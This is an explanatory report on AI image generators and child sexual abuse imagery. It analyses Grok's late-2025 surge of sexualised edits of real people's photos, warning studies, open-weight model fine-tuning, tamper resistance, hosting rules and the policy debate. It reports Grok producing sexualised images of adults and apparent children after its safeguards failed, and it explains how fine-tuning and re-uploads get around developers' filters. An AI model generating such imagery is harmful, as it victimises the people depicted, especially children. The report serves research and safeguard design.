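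xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that the company tested whether its model refused requests to create or distribute CSAM. It judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low. The card came out in September 2025, about three months before Grok began turning people's photographs into sexualised pictures. It covered a different model from the image generator, so it wasn't a failed prediction about that product, but it shows how little a refusal test on one model says about everything a company sells under the same name. For xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published after the scandal, outside testers covered various subjects but focused on catastrophic risk.

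Smaller companies face the same limits. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the video company tests its models "to the extent legally permissible", which could mean thorough proxy testing or very little testing.

### The Grok episode

On 29 December 2025, xAI's Grok gained a feature on the social network X that let users edit pictures by typing a request. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reports that people could use it to alter online photographs of real people. X then displayed the results publicly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that within days a post from Grok's account admitted "lapses in safeguards".

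The most quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 pictures from more than 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X by 8 January, and classified them with the help of AI, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). The sample contained 12,995 sexualised pictures, of which 101 appeared to show children, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* sets out. Scaling up gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, and for children

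**(101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300**

The sample contained only 101 such pictures, so sampling error alone puts the estimate anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Classification mistakes could matter more. A CCDH spokesperson said in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* that the sample was "manually reviewed". This helps, but reviewers have the same trouble as software in judging the age of people who look about 18.

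The 23,000 images may also not all be illegal, because a picture can be sexualised without meeting the legal definition of CSAM. CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. But the estimate also leaves out everything that users made privately on Grok's own app and website.

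Two other counts used different definitions. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of a separate sample of more than 20,000 pictures. Software classified 2% of that sample as showing somebody aged 18 or under, a category that includes innocent pictures and 18-year-old adults. All three counts show that sexualised pictures were a large part of what the feature produced, which is enough to conclude that the safeguards had failed.

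The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that analysts found illegal imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, after dark web forum users boasted of making it.

If CCDH's estimate is about right, roughly 1 in 200 of Grok's pictures was a sexualised image of a child. At that rate, about a third of the flags from the classifier in the earlier example would be correct, compared with 1% when abuse is rare. Grok's operators could therefore detect abuse more easily than most services can, and false alarms are a weak reason for their not acting on it.

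### What the restrictions changed

X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. A payment requirement makes users easier to identify and may deter some, but it doesn't restrict what images they can make. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images after the first restriction.

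Later tests found a partial improvement. At the turn of the year, AI Forensics had found people in minimal clothing in about half of Grok's pictures. By 13 and 14 January the share on X was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Much of that fall must have come before X's announcement on the 14th could take full effect. Grok's own website and app still produced far more explicit pictures than X did. As late as 19 January, researchers were finding generated media of people they suspected were minors.

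Removal was slower than production, and 29 of the 101 pictures of apparent children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a WIRED investigation that found explicit fakes of well-known women on Grok. Those cases involved adults, so they don't establish that the safeguards for children were still failing, but a service that can't keep out fakes of celebrities probably also has trouble keeping out fakes of less recognisable people.

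AFP reported that several countries banned Grok, and TechSpot reported that authorities in France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil opened investigations. The AI Act's new bans have since given EU regulators a direct way to act against a service like Grok.

### Who is responsible for what Grok made

X responded in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of using Grok to generate CSAM, the first such case, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026).

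People who say they are victims argue that xAI is responsible. In August, a Wyoming woman joined an existing suit, alleging that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a photograph of her as a child (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*). She is the fourth party to take legal action in that case (Chen, 2026, *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*). If her account is accurate, a check that recognised a child in the source photograph could have stopped all of those images.

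A survivor suing as Jane Doe filed a separate proposed class action in a California federal court in late August. The complaint alleges that xAI knowingly allows Grok to create non-consensual sexual images, including CSAM, and trains the chatbot on them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports a further allegation that xAI deliberately designed Grok to produce explicit material to increase its use.

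These are claims in a lawsuit that a court would have to test. The allegation about reuse matters because it would link output classification to training-data screening, which companies usually treat as separate safeguards. If a service trains on its own output, an illegal picture that the output classifier misses can end up in the training data, and hash lists won't catch it there because the picture is new. The next model may then produce such pictures more readily.

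The user's guilt doesn't determine whether the company took reasonable care, and both could be liable for the same image. Suing users can deter those who expect to be identified, but it helps the person in the picture less than blocking the request would have.

### Warnings and offers of help

When a service blocks a request, it can also warn the user that the material is illegal and offer a confidential helpline. Kale and colleagues note that providers can direct people to such resources. The best evidence on whether this works comes from pornography websites.

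Jeremy Prichard and colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2022, with a decoy website that advertised pornography featuring performers who looked barely 18. Men who saw a warning when they tried to enter were less likely to continue than men who saw none. In a second trial, a decoy site invited men to upload sexual images of women, and warnings again reduced the share who tried.

Because the trials assigned warnings at random, they are good evidence that the warnings changed what people did next. They are weaker evidence about people who want CSAM, because the advertised pornography was legal and a curious visitor is probably easier to deter than someone who has looked for abuse images for years. The trials also measured only one decision on one site, so a man who turned back may have looked elsewhere.

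The reThink project tested warnings on people closer to the group of interest. From March 2022, visitors to Pornhub's British site who searched for terms associated with child abuse saw a warning and a chatbot that offered to connect them with Stop It Now, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's helpline. A 2024 evaluation by University of Tasmania researchers found that such searches fell during the project. In about four-fifths of the sessions with a warning, the user did not search for such terms again.

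Few people accepted the chatbot's help. It appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for more information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and roughly 68 calls or chats. There was one website visit for every 5,700 appearances, but the same person may have seen the chatbot many times, and some searches were probably innocent or accidental. Even 68 conversations could be worth the small cost if a few of those people were at risk of abusing a child.

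The evaluation had no randomised comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the warning or of anything else that changed on the site. It also can't show whether people who stopped searching there lost interest or went somewhere else.

Image services would be a good place to repeat the randomised trials. A company could vary the message that follows a blocked request and count how many users try again. Unlike a trial of synthetic images as an outlet, this would not give anybody illegal material. Messages would also suit uncertain flags, because a tactful message harms an innocent user far less than a ban would. Lawless Space Theory predicts that the message would work best on a first attempt. The company could check this from its own records, but they would not show whether a user had moved to a downloadable model.

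## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and distribution

Almost none of these checks apply to a downloaded model, and its user can switch off any filter that came with it. A licence that forbids abuse helps little, because the developer can't see who breaks it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that once someone has downloaded a model, "there is no central authority capable of restricting its use".

That leaves two places to intervene. Developers can try to release models that are bad at producing abuse imagery and hard to retrain to produce it, and the companies that distribute models can make abusive versions harder to find.

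### Why altered versions account for so much misuse

A fine-tuned model draws one subject or person far more reliably than a general-purpose model does, and everyone who downloads it benefits from its maker's work. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that these derivatives, more than the models as first released, are a major source of misuse. A developer who tests only the original model is therefore not testing the versions that many abusers use. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models and found no mention of tests of how the model behaved after harmful fine-tuning.

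Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the supply of models fine-tuned to depict real people in *Deepfakes on Demand*. On one popular site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 variants tagged as depicting a celebrity, which users had downloaded about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Some of those tagged as celebrities were barely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also looked more closely at 2,083 such variants on that site and on a general repository for AI models, and found that 96% depicted women.

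These figures concern adults, and not every variant was meant for sexual pictures. Download counts are also a poor guide to how many images people make, since one person may delete the file and another may make thousands of images with it. The study is most useful for its data on suppliers. Only 2,804 people uploaded the 34,439 variants. Half of these people uploaded one variant each, while one user uploaded 975.

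### What happened when one developer filtered its data

Kamachee and colleagues also looked for signs that developers' choices affect later misuse. In October 2025 they took the ten video model families with more than 10,000 downloads a month and counted search results for each on six Reddit forums (three general and three sexual), a hosting site and an archive of that site's models. One family accounted for 16% of the results on the general forums but 40% on the sexual ones, where it and one other family together made up 86%.

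Kamachee and colleagues' most striking evidence comes from three generations of an open-weight image model released by a single developer. The developer trained the first on lightly curated web data, removed adult content from the training data for the second, and did not mention such filtering for the third. The table gives the counts from the hosting site. The figures for other variants are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

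| Generation | Search results for sexual images | Variants tagged as adult | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2022), little filtering | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | About 76,000 |
| Second (late 2022), adult content filtered | 128 | 186 | About 930 |
| Third (2023), filtering not reported | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | About 28,000 |

The fall from 179,000 results to 128 overstates the effect of filtering, because the last column shows that people hardly used the second generation for anything. Adult variants were about 200 times rarer than for the first generation, and innocent ones were about 80 times rarer. Relative to innocent variants, adult ones fell by about 60%, from 49 per hundred to 20, which is substantial but much less than the 99.9% fall in results.

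Filtering may have caused some of the model's unpopularity. One forum user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make sexual content. Others complained that it was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists, problems unrelated to the adult filter. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in design or taste may also have contributed.

The comparison also can't establish that total misuse fell, because anyone who disliked the second generation could keep using the first. Filtering made one model less attractive, but people who wanted sexual images apparently made them with its predecessor and then with its successor. The counts cover all sexual content, most of it presumably legal, and Kamachee and colleagues had to assume that the amount of sexual content rises and falls with the amount of abusive content.

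The most heavily used family of video models is a counterexample. Its developer reported, in one sentence without details, that it had scored all the training data for inappropriate content and filtered it accordingly. Either the filter missed a lot, or users restored what it had removed. Outsiders can't tell which, because the developer did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked. They contacted ten developers and received one brief reply.

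### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

Tamper resistance is how much alteration, usually further training, a model can undergo before it regains an ability its developer tried to keep out. Researchers often measure it in training steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters once using a small batch of examples. Most safeguards added after training have failed within a few hundred steps.

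The best result so far comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could be relevant to weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest, without harming their general abilities. The models still did poorly on questions about the missing subject after being fine-tuned on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was over ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

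This is still modest in absolute terms. The retraining text was about 1/1,800 of what the models had originally learned from, and the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 retraining steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the attacker's main difficulty to be finding good data. The research collection they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

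That difficulty mostly disappears with images, because innocent pictures of children and legal pornography are both plentiful, and many offenders already hold large collections of abuse images. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small subset of documents, and much less well for general tendencies such as using toxic language. A model's ability to depict a child or a naked adult does not depend on a few rare documents, so a result about specialist biology in text models is weak evidence that filtering would work as well for image models.

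The closest test with images had a similar result. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on collections that differed in size and in their share of unsafe pictures, a category that covered violence and weapons as well as nudity. Each model then generated 10,000 pictures, mostly from prompts designed to elicit unsafe ones, and software classified them. The share of output classified as unsafe was 16.6% when the training data contained no unsafe pictures, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, and 26.4% when 9.6% were.

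Kale and colleagues' experiment with hair and glasses left open whether the number of unwanted examples matters or their share of the data. Friedrich and colleagues' design helps answer this. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures produced 26.2% unsafe output in a collection of a million but 20.6% in a collection of eight million. This suggests that the share matters, which is encouraging for anyone filtering billions of pictures. But even with a share of zero, the models still produced a good deal of unsafe output, and a much stricter filter only lowered it to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues think the models were combining individually safe pictures into unsafe scenes, much as in concept fusion.

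They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of polished images containing nothing unsafe. The cleanest model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The filtered language models had withstood harmless fine-tuning, so this result is a direct reason to doubt that their durability carries over to image models. The increase may partly reflect better image quality, since software recognises unsafe content more easily in realistic pictures. Filtering kept some of its advantage, though the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

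Friedrich and colleagues did not test illegal material and warn against reading their results as evidence about it. The study closest to CSAM, by Creţu and colleagues, is less encouraging still. They fine-tuned models on pictures of children and concluded that filtering images of children out of the training data gives "no protection to open-weight models".

### Erasing a concept and resisting retraining

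Concept erasure is a cheaper alternative to retraining a model on filtered data. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that a request for the unwanted concept produces something else. The model often retains what it learned earlier, and Kamachee and colleagues note that a small amount of fine-tuning can partly bring the concept back.

Erasure makes more sense where users can't access the model's parameters. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large hosting site uses a form of erasure in its own online image generator to prevent CSAM. This safeguard doesn't apply to models that people download from the site.

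Newer methods are designed to make a model resist retraining. Kamachee and colleagues describe one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still letting the model learn harmless subjects. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10,000 steps in the language experiment, because the models and data differ and the number of examples in a step can vary.

A more drastic idea is to build a model that degrades if someone trains it for a forbidden purpose. Researchers first demonstrated this with text classifiers and have since tried similar approaches on image models. Kale and colleagues identify two gaps that matter for CSAM. Almost no one has built a model that tolerates fine-tuning on images of children or on adult sexual content separately but degrades when trained on both. There is also little protection against the small add-on files that offenders prefer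 to full retraining.

Building this kind of resistance usually requires using the harmful material. *DETER* (2026), for example, examines whether developers can use the data that a filter would remove to make a model harder to fine-tune in that area. A company can do this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology, but doing it for CSAM would run into the legal limits on using the images. Kale and colleagues call for methods that don't need the harmful material.

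### Rules on hosting sites

Most people get open-weight models and their variants from a few large hosting sites, so those sites' rules affect how easy misuse is. Hawkins and colleagues compared the rules of two sites. One, a general repository, banned content published without the consent of the people it depicted, but they still found almost 200 deepfake variants there. The other, a site for image models, banned sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban deepfake variants, and it hosted tens of thousands of them.

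The image-model site did enforce its rule on children. Hawkins and colleagues found no variants there designed for photorealistic pictures of minors. The site reported that it had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing roughly five to ten a month. This suggests that a host can keep a category of model off its pages. But the researchers searched by names, tags and descriptions, so they could have missed abusive models that uploaders had deliberately mislabelled. Offenders also have other ways to share models, such as the dark web forum where the IWF found 202 of them.

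In May 2025, after new regulation and pressure from payment processors, the image-model site banned all models of real people. In response, a group of users archived more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to the general repository, according to 404 Media reports cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite several removal requests. Journalists also found models of celebrities who were under 18 when the source pictures were taken, although the repository's rules prohibited sexual content involving minors.

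Data from Hawkins and colleagues give a rough count of the models available before this ban. The 5,000 re-uploaded models equal about 15% of the variants they had counted five months earlier, or about two months of new uploads at the December 2024 rate. If most of the others were not available anywhere equally public, the ban greatly reduced easy access. But the two counts cover different sites and dates, and some of the most popular models may be among those that remained available. Neither count shows how many people stopped using the models, which matters more than the number of files.

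Withdrawing an old model from a hosting site has a similar effect. It can't recall existing copies, but it could reduce new downloads. More than two years after its release, one of the lightly filtered image models was getting over three million downloads a month from the general repository. Some of those were surely automated or repeated, but the total is too high to have come only from people who already had the model.

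### Screening uploads without making pictures

To enforce a ban, a host needs to know what each uploaded model does. Generating test images would be slow for most uploads, and illegal for those that produce child sexual abuse imagery. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, the image-model site still depends on users and outsiders to report harmful models.

Suriyakumar and colleagues have developed one way to inspect a model's abilities without producing the output. Their program installs an add-on in its base model, feeds in random noise and records the model's internal activity without turning it into a picture. A classifier then compares that activity with the activity from add-ons whose purpose is known. Authorised organisations held the abusive examples, so the researchers didn't need to possess any abuse images or train a model on them.

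In tests on add-ons for three base models, the detection program identified every known abusive example (18, 34 and 74 respectively). With only 18 examples, though, the true detection rate could be as low as about 85%. The program wrongly flagged 4.2% of ordinary add-ons for one base model and under 1% for the other two. Some apparent false alarms among pornographic add-ons may have been correct, because their full training data is unknown.

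As with other classifiers, most flags would be wrong if abusive uploads are rare. A host could reasonably withhold a flagged file until someone has checked its source and description, but would need stronger evidence before reporting the uploader to the police.

The method is meant to detect add-ons trained directly on abuse material. It doesn't cover every way of combining files that are lawful on their own, and it doesn't reach uploaders who avoid the big sites.

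### Payment firms, search engines and app stores

Other companies can put pressure on hosts and apps. The clearest example is the ban of May 2025, when the threat of losing card payments evidently influenced the site. Cutting off payments to the people who uploaded the models would hardly have discouraged them, since Hawkins and colleagues estimate that all the celebrity models together had earned about $1,500 in tips. Payment firms can't put the same pressure on a forum where people share models for praise.

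Evidence on search engines comes from copyright piracy. Kamachee and colleagues cite research in which removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%. Pirated copies remained available to anyone who looked hard enough, but some people didn't bother. The comparison is limited because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy a legal copy, while an abusive model has no lawful version. Someone who can't find one may stop looking or may look harder.

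App stores can act against apps that millions of people could otherwise easily install. Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes, according to a letter described in an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The same threat could work against the makers of "nudify" apps, but not against a person who runs a downloaded model on a desktop computer.

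### Who moves and who stops

Criminologists use "displacement" to mean that people who are blocked from offending in one way offend somewhere else or by another method. This differs from the claim that imagery displaces contact offending. For image generators, the question is whether people turn to another tool or source when a service blocks them or a site removes the model they wanted.

How people respond to losing access to a tool depends heavily on who they are. A 15-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate may try an app that is readily available but give up if it is gone. Someone with a lasting sexual interest in children has more reason to learn to run a model himself. In the invented example below, a site removes models used by 10,000 people, most of them casual users who make few images.

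| Group (all figures invented) | Users before | Share who stop | Users after | Images a month before | Images a month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users, 5 images each | 9,000 | 70% | 2,700 | 45,000 | 13,500 |
| Committed users, 200 images each | 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 200,000 | 190,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 64% | 3,650 | 245,000 | 203,500 |

The removal reduces the number of users by almost two-thirds but the number of images by only 17%, so whether it was worthwhile depends on which harm is considered. If each casual user targets a different classmate, thousands of children escape victimisation, even though a hotline that counts images would record only a small drop.

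The real shares are much harder to establish. The re-uploading of 5,000 models shows that some committed users will work to undo a ban, but it provides little evidence of how many casual users gave up. People avoided the image model with filtered training data, but they had other tools available. Neither source tracks individuals from one tool to the next. Hosts could publish how many people searched for removed models in the months before and after a ban, and researchers could survey users anonymously about what they did next.

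Casual users may respond more to obstacles. Kamachee and colleagues argue that even small ones matter because many of the people making such images are minors with little technical skill. Lawless Space Theory likewise predicts that people choose the space with the least friction and tend to stay there. But obstacles that rely on users' lack of skill may not last. Davy found forum members with no apparent technical background teaching one another, and one dark web user quoted by the Internet Watch Foundation expects AI agents to do all the work within a year or two.

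Pushing users off ordinary hosting sites can also make things worse, because a person might end up on a forum where others trade photographs of abuse and encourage him to join in. This risk is a reason to pair removals with warnings and offers of help, but a weaker reason to leave abusive models on popular sites, where many more people would come across them.

### The case for open release and the replies

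Defenders of open-weight models have strong arguments. Anyone can inspect such a model, adapt it to a language or trade that big companies neglect, and use it without sending private material to a company's servers. Open release also keeps a few firms from controlling a powerful technology. Safety research depends on it too, as Suriyakumar and colleagues could not have tested their screening method without access to models' internal activity.

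Some defenders add that restrictions now come too late, because capable models are already on people's computers and another developer will release the next one anyway. They are right about the abilities those models already have, but less convincing about new ones. Open-weight image models had been available for years before the IWF's count of AI-generated abuse videos jumped in 2025, when several open-weight video models came out. The timing doesn't prove that those releases caused the rise, but decisions about later models evidently still mattered after image models were available.

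Filtering by developers also seems to make some difference. Across 17 open-weight image models released between October 2022 and early 2026, Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year, while nudity stayed roughly flat. They think this is because developers filter sexual content and largely ignore other unsafe content. But restricting nudity also limits lawful users. Kamachee and colleagues note that the ability to make consensual adult content is nearly the same as the ability to make abusive content.

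They recommend safeguards rather than a ban on open release. One is staged release, in which a developer first offers the model through its own servers, perhaps to a small group of testers, watches how people misuse it, fixes what it can and only then publishes the parameters. This order is useful because nobody can recall the parameters once they are published. X could restrict Grok's image editing within weeks of launching it, but the developer of a downloadable model can improve only the next version.

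Staged release has two limits. During the trial period, a company sees only what people do when they know it can see them, and the offenders whom the IWF observes often avoid hosted services for that reason. Any fix also has to survive fine-tuning, and most haven't. A delay is harder on an academic group that can't afford to run a service than on a large company. None of the ten video developers reported using staged release.

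The law could give developers a stronger reason to take such steps. Since April 2025, Arkansas has allowed its attorney general to sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. Britain's offence for tools covers people who adapt a model for abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation wants the government to go further and require companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release. For an open-weight model, the evaluation would need to include fine-tuned versions, because testing only the original would miss much of the risk.
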